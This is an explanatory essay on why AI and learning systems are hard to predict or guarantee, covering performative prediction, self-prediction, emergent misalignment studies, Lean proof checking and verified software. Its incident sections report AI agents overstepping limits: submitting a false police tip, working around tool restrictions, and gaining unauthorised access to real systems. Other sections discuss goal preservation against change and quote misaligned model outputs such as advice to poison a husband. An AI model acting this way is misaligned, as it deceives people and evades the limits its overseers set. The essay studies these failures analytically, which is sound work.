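Only some of these are limits on what a system could know. A robot that ignores the cleaner because its score doesn't include cleaners might have foreseen the accident if it had considered the cleaner. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen effects are not always bad.

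Public predictions are especially difficult because they can change what they predict, and better information about the present may not fix this. Suppose the courier robot posts a forecast each morning of the noon wait for the lift, using the previous day's actual wait. If it forecasts a long wait, some people take the stairs and the wait is shorter. The table shows the forecasts, in minutes, for two buildings, where people in the second react more strongly to them.

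| How the wait depends on the forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 0.5 × forecast | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 6.63 | 6.69 | 6.66 |
| 20 − 2 × forecast, but never below 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In both buildings, a forecast of 6⅔ minutes would come true. The robot's forecasts approach that number in the first building, but in the second they end up alternating between 0 and 20 minutes.

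*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general theory of this effect. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when a system uses the prediction rule θ. The rule is "performatively stable" if no other rule would have a lower average loss on outcomes from D(θ). In other words, it is the best rule for the situation that it creates. Repeatedly retraining on the latest outcomes is certain to approach a stable rule if

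ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the rule.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the rule or the data change.

The result also requires the loss to be smooth and to curve upwards everywhere. For squared error, γ/β is 1. In the lift example, ε is 0.5 in the first building, so retraining works, and 2 in the second, where it fails.

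This guarantee depends on a limit to how strongly people react, which the robot may not know. Even a stable rule may not be the best one available, because another rule might lead to outcomes that are easier to predict.

Sometimes no public forecast can be right. Suppose a system publicly forecasts the wait for a lift. If the forecast is above five minutes, everyone takes the stairs and the wait for the lift is two minutes. If the forecast is five minutes or less, everyone takes the lift and the wait is ten minutes. Every forecast is therefore wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast of an election must exist if the result varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps like the one in this example. The system could keep its forecast private, but people would still react to what they saw it do.

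### Predicting its own behaviour

To predict what will happen to the box beside the glass door, the courier has to predict whether it will come back and move the box. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a predicting machine cannot fully predict itself, even if it follows exact rules. For a computer, one version of the argument runs as follows.

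1. Suppose that at eleven o'clock the robot's computer begins to calculate its complete state at noon. It knows its own program and receives no outside input.
2. The calculation changes the computer's memory, so the prediction must take the calculation itself into account.
3. The only way to find the result is to work through every step the computer will take before noon, including the steps of this calculation.
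4. Working through a step takes at least one step.
5. So the calculation cannot finish before noon, and its result comes too late to be a prediction.

Popper compared a machine that tries to keep a complete record of itself to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write about one day of his life and falls further behind as he writes.

The argument depends on the third step. There is often a shortcut, especially if the prediction can leave out some details. A robot that always returns to its dock at six can predict at eleven that it will be there at six, without simulating its afternoon. A system can also know its own program, since a program can read its own text, so a lack of that knowledge is not the problem.

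Even with unlimited time, the robot could not always predict its own answers. If it is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The proof about the halting problem uses the same kind of self-reference. This argument applies only if the robot must give a definite answer, and must give it in the same response that it is predicting. An engineer who knew the program could predict the answer correctly and write it down where the robot could not see it.

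Popper took his argument as evidence against determinism, the view that the past fixes everything that happens. But the robot in the argument follows fixed rules throughout. What the argument limits is prediction by the robot itself. (Engineers have a different problem in predicting a robot that learns, because they do not know what it will experience.)

In practice, AI agents often misjudge much simpler things about themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, tested whether language models could predict if they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

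### Whether unknown effects undermine choice

If most of an action's effects are unknown, choosing by the few that are known may seem pointless. The philosopher James Lenman raised this problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

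Much smaller acts can have effects like these. If the courier holds the lift for someone, that person gets home a few seconds later. A slight delay can change when a couple conceives, and so which child is born. That child will affect other people, who will have different children in turn. Within a few centuries, the world's population may consist of different people from those who would otherwise have lived, and nobody can tell whether they will be better or worse off.

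A common reply is that these unknown effects cancel out. Let F be the foreseeable advantage of one action over another, and U the difference between their unforeseen effects. The expected advantage is

F + E[U],

where E[U] is the average of U, weighted by probability. If a given benefit is always as likely as a harm of the same size, E[U] is zero and only F matters. For example, if F is 1 and U is equally likely to be 1,000 or −1,000, the expected advantage is 1. The choice will still turn out worse than the alternative half the time. What cancels is the expectation, so F can be a good reason for a choice without guaranteeing a good result.

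Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities. Not knowing which outcome is more likely does not obviously mean that all are equally likely, and treating all possibilities equally gives different probabilities depending on how one divides them up. He also thought that a tiny foreseeable advantage would be a very weak reason to choose an action when the unforeseeable stakes are so large.

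The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the equal treatment is reasonable in cases like the lift. For any story in which holding the lift leads to disaster, there is a matching one in which not holding it does, and we have no evidence for either over the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives us no reason to ignore the effects we can foresee.

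She was more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing children's deaths, for example, may affect population growth, which may affect incomes, politics and the environment. Some of these effects look good and others bad, but they are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

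The fire door poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that propping it open saves two minutes, while a serious accident would be as bad as losing a million minutes. If the robot's evidence is compatible with any probability of an accident between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, the expected result could be anything from a gain of 1.9 minutes to a loss of 8 minutes. The robot could pick a probability in the middle, but its evidence does not support that number over the others. Greaves considers representing such uncertainty with a range of probabilities. The options may then be impossible to rank, so that either is permissible. She does not find this fully satisfying as an account of how to make important decisions.

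Lenman's argument is therefore a serious problem for only some choices. The courier can justifiably hold the lift because it has no reason to think that the distant effects favour letting the doors close. With the fire door, it could look for better evidence or prefer an action that is easy to reverse. It could also follow a rule against propping open fire doors, which would let it decide without a forecast.

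### AI agents with unintended effects

On 18 July 2026 an AI agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

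Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more detail from Anthropic's account. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In the tip, the agent claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website had not given a description.

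At least one failure of foresight was human, since whoever wrote the instructions had not allowed for a form like this one. It is less clear what the model failed to foresee, though it may have treated the form as an exercise and not connected it with detectives and a grieving family. But the tip was also false, and a model can avoid making up a statement without predicting who will read it.

Other incidents involved explicit limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

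- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

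Persisting despite a restriction is different from lacking foresight. If a courier robot props open a fire door because it does not know that this lets smoke through, learning about smoke may change what it does. If the door has a "keep shut" sign, the robot can obey it without knowing anything about smoke. A robot that reads the sign and finds another way to wedge the door open has disregarded a restriction, and a better forecast may not stop it.

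Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Any model that believed its instructions would have been wrong about the effects of its actions, however carefully it reasoned. One way to check whether missing information explains a system's behaviour is to supply that information and see whether the behaviour changes.

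That false belief explains only part of the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The test shows that a better forecast does not always change an agent's behaviour. It does not show how often agents disregard harm they have foreseen, because it used only one transcript, in a setting that asked for a cyberattack.

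Even tracing effects afterwards was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Some safeguards work even when the agent does not foresee what its actions will cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The designers still have to anticipate which kinds of action to block.

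## Why learning makes behaviour hard to guarantee in advance

Suppose an engineer proves on Monday that the courier robot, with its current program and memory, will never take a parcel marked "fragile" down the ramp. During the week the robot learns that the lift is slow, that print room staff complain about late parcels, and that most torn labels mean nothing. By Friday what it has learned leads it to act differently, and the proof no longer covers its behaviour.

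An engineer could run the robot's learning rule forward to check how the robot will behave on Friday only if they knew everything it would experience that week, which depends on who sends parcels, what breaks and what people tell it. The alternative is to prove that the property holds whatever the robot learns, which is possible only if something limits what learning can change.

### The Muehlhauser–Wang dialogue

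In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Pei Wang discussed this problem with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. The institute studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Muehlhauser recommended speeding up safety research and slowing capabilities research so that the first AGI would be safe. Wang replied that nobody can design an AGI that is certain to be safe.

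Wang's main reason was that an adaptive system derives new goals from its initial ones, using beliefs it forms from experience. Suppose the courier's initial goal is to deliver parcels on time. It comes to believe that people standing in corridors delay it, so it adopts the goal of keeping corridors clear and starts sounding its horn at anyone who stops to talk. The initial goal does not logically imply the new one. Wang added that derived goals can conflict, and that the initial goals may stop dominating the system's decisions. To control all this, a designer would have to control everything the system experiences, which Wang considered practically impossible.

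Wang also argued that the right goals would not be enough to prevent damage. A system can cause it in a new situation because it lacks the relevant knowledge, as the courier did when it left a box beside the glass door.

Muehlhauser accepted that a system's instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else, change with experience. But he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, and quoted an argument from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If the courier wants parcels delivered next year, keeping that goal until then will probably get more of them delivered, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from changing.

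His other reply was that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. If a machine has plenty of knowledge and resources, and we know its final goals, we can be fairly confident that it will achieve them. Muehlhauser's example was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to play through Super Mario Bros. within 30 minutes. We could expect it to finish even though we could not list its moves.

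Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) have since challenged the argument about final goals in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that abandoning a goal does not in itself mean failing to take a necessary step towards any goal the agent has. Once the courier no longer wants to deliver parcels, it can leave them all undelivered without frustrating any of its goals. If they are right, rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, although keeping them may still be useful and common.

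Even if Bostrom's argument succeeds, it shows only that agents tend to keep their goals. An agent with limited knowledge may not notice that many small adjustments have changed what it pursues, and developers who retrain a model change it regardless of any reasons it has to stay the same. Stable goals would also be reassuring only if they were good, and Muehlhauser did not think anyone knew how to specify what people want.

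The point about outcomes is correct, so unpredictable steps do not by themselves rule out a guarantee. The courier's round of crated and loose parcels was certain to end after 25 steps in any order, as long as nobody added a parcel and every step succeeded. But Muehlhauser's prediction assumes ample knowledge and resources for the task, whereas Wang was discussing systems that lack them. A prediction that the system will reach its goal also leaves out everything else that happens on the way, such as the courier cracking a door while delivering all the parcels by five.

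Muehlhauser and Wang therefore disagreed less than they seemed to about whether safety could be guaranteed. Muehlhauser conceded that "Friendly AI", his institute's name for safe AI, looked impossible at the time, but he wanted more research because he thought it might be necessary anyway. Wang wrote that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety but would leave an ordinary, unintelligent computer. This overstated the choice designers face, because they can also fix one component and let the rest learn.

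### Education instead of proof

Wang proposed education as an alternative to proof. *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), a short paper he wrote with Bieger and Thórisson, develops the idea.

1. An AGI's behaviour will depend on its experience in a complex environment as well as on its design. Nobody can therefore prove in advance that it will be safe.
2. The first AGI will start with little knowledge and few skills, like a baby. At that stage it will not be able to charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how intelligent it is.
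3. It cannot go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. Developers can watch for rapid self-improvement, attempts to acquire resources and harmful skills, and intervene.
4. In the meantime they have great influence over what it learns. They can teach it peaceful ways of achieving its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. It is unlikely to consider using skills in which it has had no training.
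5. So developers should build such systems with care, educate them, and let them develop only as far as the developers are comfortable with.

Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a limited AGI would try to destroy humanity. It might have more useful plans or see people as partners, and it would know that a failed attempt could get it destroyed.

Educating an AI system cannot guarantee how it will behave, as Wang told Muehlhauser, and neither can proof. A teacher sees how the system behaves in a finite number of lessons, and the system then meets situations unlike them, which is another case of distribution shift. Parents and schools have the same problem with children, but they know a great deal about how earlier children turned out.

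The second step also fits today's language models badly, because they are pretrained on text about fraud, poisons and war before anyone begins to teach them how to behave. Bieger and colleagues expected a system to gain vast amounts of knowledge once it could both read and use the internet, and wanted developers to prevent that if it might lead to explosive growth.

Commenters on Muehlhauser and Wang's exchange raised a different objection. One accepted that building an AGI might be like raising a child, only with far more uncertainty about the result, and concluded that it "sounds like a really bad thing to be trying to do". On this view, Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, since safety was unattainable, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research. Another replied that most children grow up to be average people. A third asked how dangerous an average person would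 be with superhuman power.

Wang answered the call for delay by arguing that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that researchers would learn how to educate an AGI mostly by working with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser wondered whether the same reasoning would justify making a bird flu virus more deadly to learn about safety. He also pointed out that some useful work, such as finding out what people want, can be done without an AGI to practise on.

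How fast to build a system should depend on whether its mistakes can be undone, as well as on how predictable it is. A bad try at one of the courier's two hatches lost a single delivery, but the wrong locking door would have trapped the courier permanently. Wang's case for learning by building is strong for systems whose mistakes are as minor as a missed delivery. It does not support building a system that might not recover from its first serious mistake, and the readers' objection is right about such systems.

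The 2015 paper partly accepts this. A developer who lets a system develop only as far as they are comfortable with will go slowly whenever their understanding of the system lags behind its abilities. That policy works only if tests reveal harmful changes soon after they happen and the developer is willing to stop.

### Checking each change before it happens

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can keep a guarantee up to date for every self-modifying program by checking each change before allowing it.

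Let P be a property of what a program computes, such as "gives an answer to every question". Let Φ (phi) be a modification rule, which takes the text of any program and produces the text of a modified one. Φ leaves P unchanged for a program if the program has P both before and after the modification, or has it at neither time. No algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ leaves P unchanged, provided that:

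- what the modified program computes depends only on what the original computed, and not on how someone wrote it
- a program that never outputs anything lacks P, and still lacks it after modification
- at least one program, q, has P and loses it.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether Φ leaves P unchanged. The first condition makes this a property of what a program computes, and the property is non-trivial because the silent program has it and q does not.

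The halting problem makes it impossible to predict in general whether a modification, such as one made by learning, will cause a program to lose a property P. If a program q has P but loses it when modified, we can write another program that first runs an arbitrary program R and then behaves like q. This new program has P and loses it when modified if R halts, and otherwise lacks P both before and after the modification. A method that always predicted whether P would be lost could therefore determine whether any program R halts, which no algorithm can do.

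The theorem does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that, even when we know a program has P now, no algorithm can decide whether it will have P after the next modification. The difficulty in the proof may lie in finding out whether the program has P to begin with. In the paper's own example, P is "gives an answer to every question", and the modification deletes every answer except the one to question 0. Every program that has P loses it, so if we know that a program has P, we also know that it won't have P after the modification.

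For some other modifications, however, no algorithm can always decide whether a safe robot will stay safe. Suppose that in minute k the courier robot's program runs another program, R, for k steps, and rings a bell if R has halted by then. The robot's program contains no unlock command, so we know that it never unlocks the server room. Now suppose a modification replaces ringing the bell with unlocking the server room. The modified robot will eventually unlock the room if R halts, and never will if R runs forever. No algorithm can decide for every R whether it halts, so none can decide for every such robot whether the modification makes it unsafe.

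Although these results rule out a checker that works for every program and every modification, a system can still be restricted to modifications that cannot destroy P. Suppose a separate controller operates the courier's locks and ignores any command to open the server room, and learning can change the robot's routes, beliefs and vocabulary but not the controller. The robot cannot unlock the room on the first day, and no permitted change gives it the means, so it still cannot after any number of changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply to a modification rule restricted in this way, but holds that the restriction sacrifices capacity for self-improvement.

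The drawback may be small. The courier robot can keep learning about the building for as long as it runs, which contradicts the paper's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the guarantee covers only what the controller controls. It does not ensure that parcels reach the right floor, and the robot might learn to ask a passer-by to open the server room.

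Many developers rely on tests, which they repeat after each update. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of systems that passes every round of tests but always gets the next question wrong. After update t, the testers try questions 0 to t, and the system answers all of these correctly and every later question wrongly. A real system would be unlikely to fail in such a regular pattern, but language models have failed in similar, less regular ways.

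### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples contained a programming request followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples indicated that the code was insecure.

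The researchers originally wanted to know whether a model could describe its own habits. The retrained model reasonably rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, but it also rated its own alignment at only 40. The researchers therefore asked it some ordinary questions. When they asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. It advised a user who had "had enough" of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment.

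The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The team had fixed the set of 48 beforehand, so 5.9% is the fairer estimate.

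Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not have it either. Flawed code alone therefore could not explain the result, and the code's apparent purpose seemed to matter too.

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising various possible findings would be. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, these researchers found the actual results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the references to Hitler. Their surprise is strong evidence that inspecting a system's training examples may not reveal what it will learn from them. All 6,000 examples existed before training began, so anyone could have read them, whereas the courier's engineer cannot see next week's experience.

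Later studies produced the effect in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned, but training it on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also caused misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects.

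Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results could depend on details as minor as the length of the training responses.

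Researchers disagree about the cause. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona", a type of character the model had probably learned from its original training text. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that the model adopts a single evil character. In one of the models it studied, the internal patterns produced by insecure code and by bad medical advice had almost nothing in common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

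Li and colleagues also showed that the damage is partly predictable. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the planned training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closest questions tended to receive the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using whichever layer of each model gave the best result. The method might help a developer decide which subjects to test first, but it does not show that any particular answer will be safe.

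Further training does not always repair a misaligned model. In Miles Wang and colleagues' tests, about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this kind of repair can hide the problem. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when asked to reply in the format of Python code, which resembled the insecure code they had been trained on.

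Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When insecure code made up 90% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the instructions asked for the code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

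A developer who had tested only the road trip would have concluded that the model was safe. This is a serious problem for Bieger and colleagues' plan to stop a system's development at the first worrying sign, because the sign may appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to test. For example, Betley's team found no misalignment in their original tests of models trained on insecure code for a security class, but misalignment appeared when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and mentioned an educational purpose in the test questions.

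## Which guarantees remain possible

Anyone with the table of travel times can check the courier robot's claim that a round takes 44 minutes. The check doesn't depend on how the robot found the round, what it learned last week, or whether its training went wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

An answer can therefore be guaranteed even if the system that produced it is not. If a checker accepts only correct answers, its acceptance guarantees that an answer is correct, even if the answer began as a guess. This also holds for systems that keep learning, as long as the checker stays the same. The evidence a system supplies for such a check is called a certificate. For the 44-minute round, the certificate is the list of stops in order. For the claim that no round of four places in a ring takes less than 14 minutes, it is the sum of the two quickest links at each place.

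This kind of guarantee does not ensure that there will be an answer. The robot also cannot supply a certificate for some questions, such as whether the accounts department is still on the fourth floor.

### How a proof checker works

Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that tries to multiply a number by a word. Lean, the language of the machine-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, extends this to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of that statement as an object of that type.

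A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. If f is such a function and p is a proof of P, then f(p) is a proof of Q. Lean checks that p proves the statement f requires, and rejects f(p) if it doesn't. Similarly, a proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes any whole number n and returns a proof that n has the property. Checking this one function covers infinitely many numbers, which testing cannot do.

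A small part of Lean, its kernel, makes these comparisons. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs. It can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the proofs it produces. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, stresses in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, including those from an attacker.

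People can therefore rely on proofs that nobody will ever read. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory compiling the proof, but one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory compiled it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

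About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the Xena Project confirms that the three withdrawn ones did not, so no proof checker had been run on the faulty argument. If someone had written it in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step, because the statement with the wrong sign would not have matched the one the next step required. OpenAI warned in its notes, which Fortnow quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

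The Lean code that accompanies a paper does not always cover the paper's main result. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily have assumed that the checker had accepted the whole paper.

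OpenAI's refutation of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December has a smaller gap of this kind. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's usual smooth structure, so one exception is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one exception, but the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

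### What a checked proof still depends on

A checker's guarantee fails if the checker has a bug. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), no one reported a bug that let the kernel accept false statements during Lean 3's entire release history. By 2026, however, AI systems had become very good at finding bugs.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that we always reach 1 if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted the disproof because it failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

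Programmers had written other checkers for Lean to protect against such mistakes, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting a different bug. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a million. That figure does not apply when someone can search for a proof that gets past both checkers.

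Paulson (2026) objected in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that no independent checker was known to have caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, had caught all of them. These were deliberate attacks, so they show that a second checker makes an attack harder, but not that second checkers often catch honest errors.

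A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Joachim Breitner did this with a new checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under his supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which assumes that a certain version of set theory contains no contradictions. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also make it accept a false proof. To reduce that risk, Lean now includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, with a different compiler.

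Mathematicians cannot remove the assumption about set theory, because every proof starts from some assumptions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning free of contradiction, exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many extremely large infinite sets added is consistent too. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction, but the guarantee depends on there being none.

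### Specifications and intentions

Even a perfect checker can only establish that a proof matches a statement. Someone also has to establish that the statement means what people think it does. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement and trying to prove it would reveal the problem.

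A specification that is too easy to meet is more dangerous. Suppose someone requires a sorting program's output to be in ascending order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

Reading the statement may itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false. But a successful proof would not reveal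 a definition that was too broad, because extra items on the list make the theorem easier to prove.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from people or AI systems that might cheat. The person who wants the proof first writes the statement and its definitions in a separate file. Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes every chosen kernel. This prevents the prover from changing the statement, but it does not correct a mistake in the person's file.

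When the website Artificial Wasteland rechecked its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted all of them. But its *The Footprint Moved* lists thirteen statements on the site that claimed more than the files proved and needed correcting. This is a small sample from one website.

Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with a definition they agree on. Everyday instructions are harder to check against what people mean. A courier can comply with a seemingly precise instruction like "Never take a parcel marked 'fragile' down the ramp" by peeling off the label first, and then take the fragile parcel down the ramp anyway.

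### Verified software

Proofs about software also require the real machine to behave like its mathematical description. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel) that controls what each program on a computer may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code can do only what its specification allows. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

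The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein, 2013) removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

Researchers also proved that seL4 can stop one program from passing information to another, but their proof left out how long operations take. David Cock and colleagues measured timing leaks in *The Last Mile* (2014). For example, one program could use a shared memory cache to slow another down in a pattern that carried a message. These leaks did not contradict the proof, but a user who wanted secrecy would still count them as a failure.

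CompCert is a compiler for C. Xavier Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, proved that if CompCert produces a program without reporting an error, that program behaves as the source code allows. The theorem does not cover source code whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as code that reads past the end of a list. It also depends on accurate descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions.

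In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with millions of random programs and reported more than 325 new bugs in total. In CompCert, they found faults in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof did not cover at the time. They also found that CompCert's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After Leroy's team fixed these faults, they found no further case in which CompCert produced a wrong program, despite using about six years of processor time.

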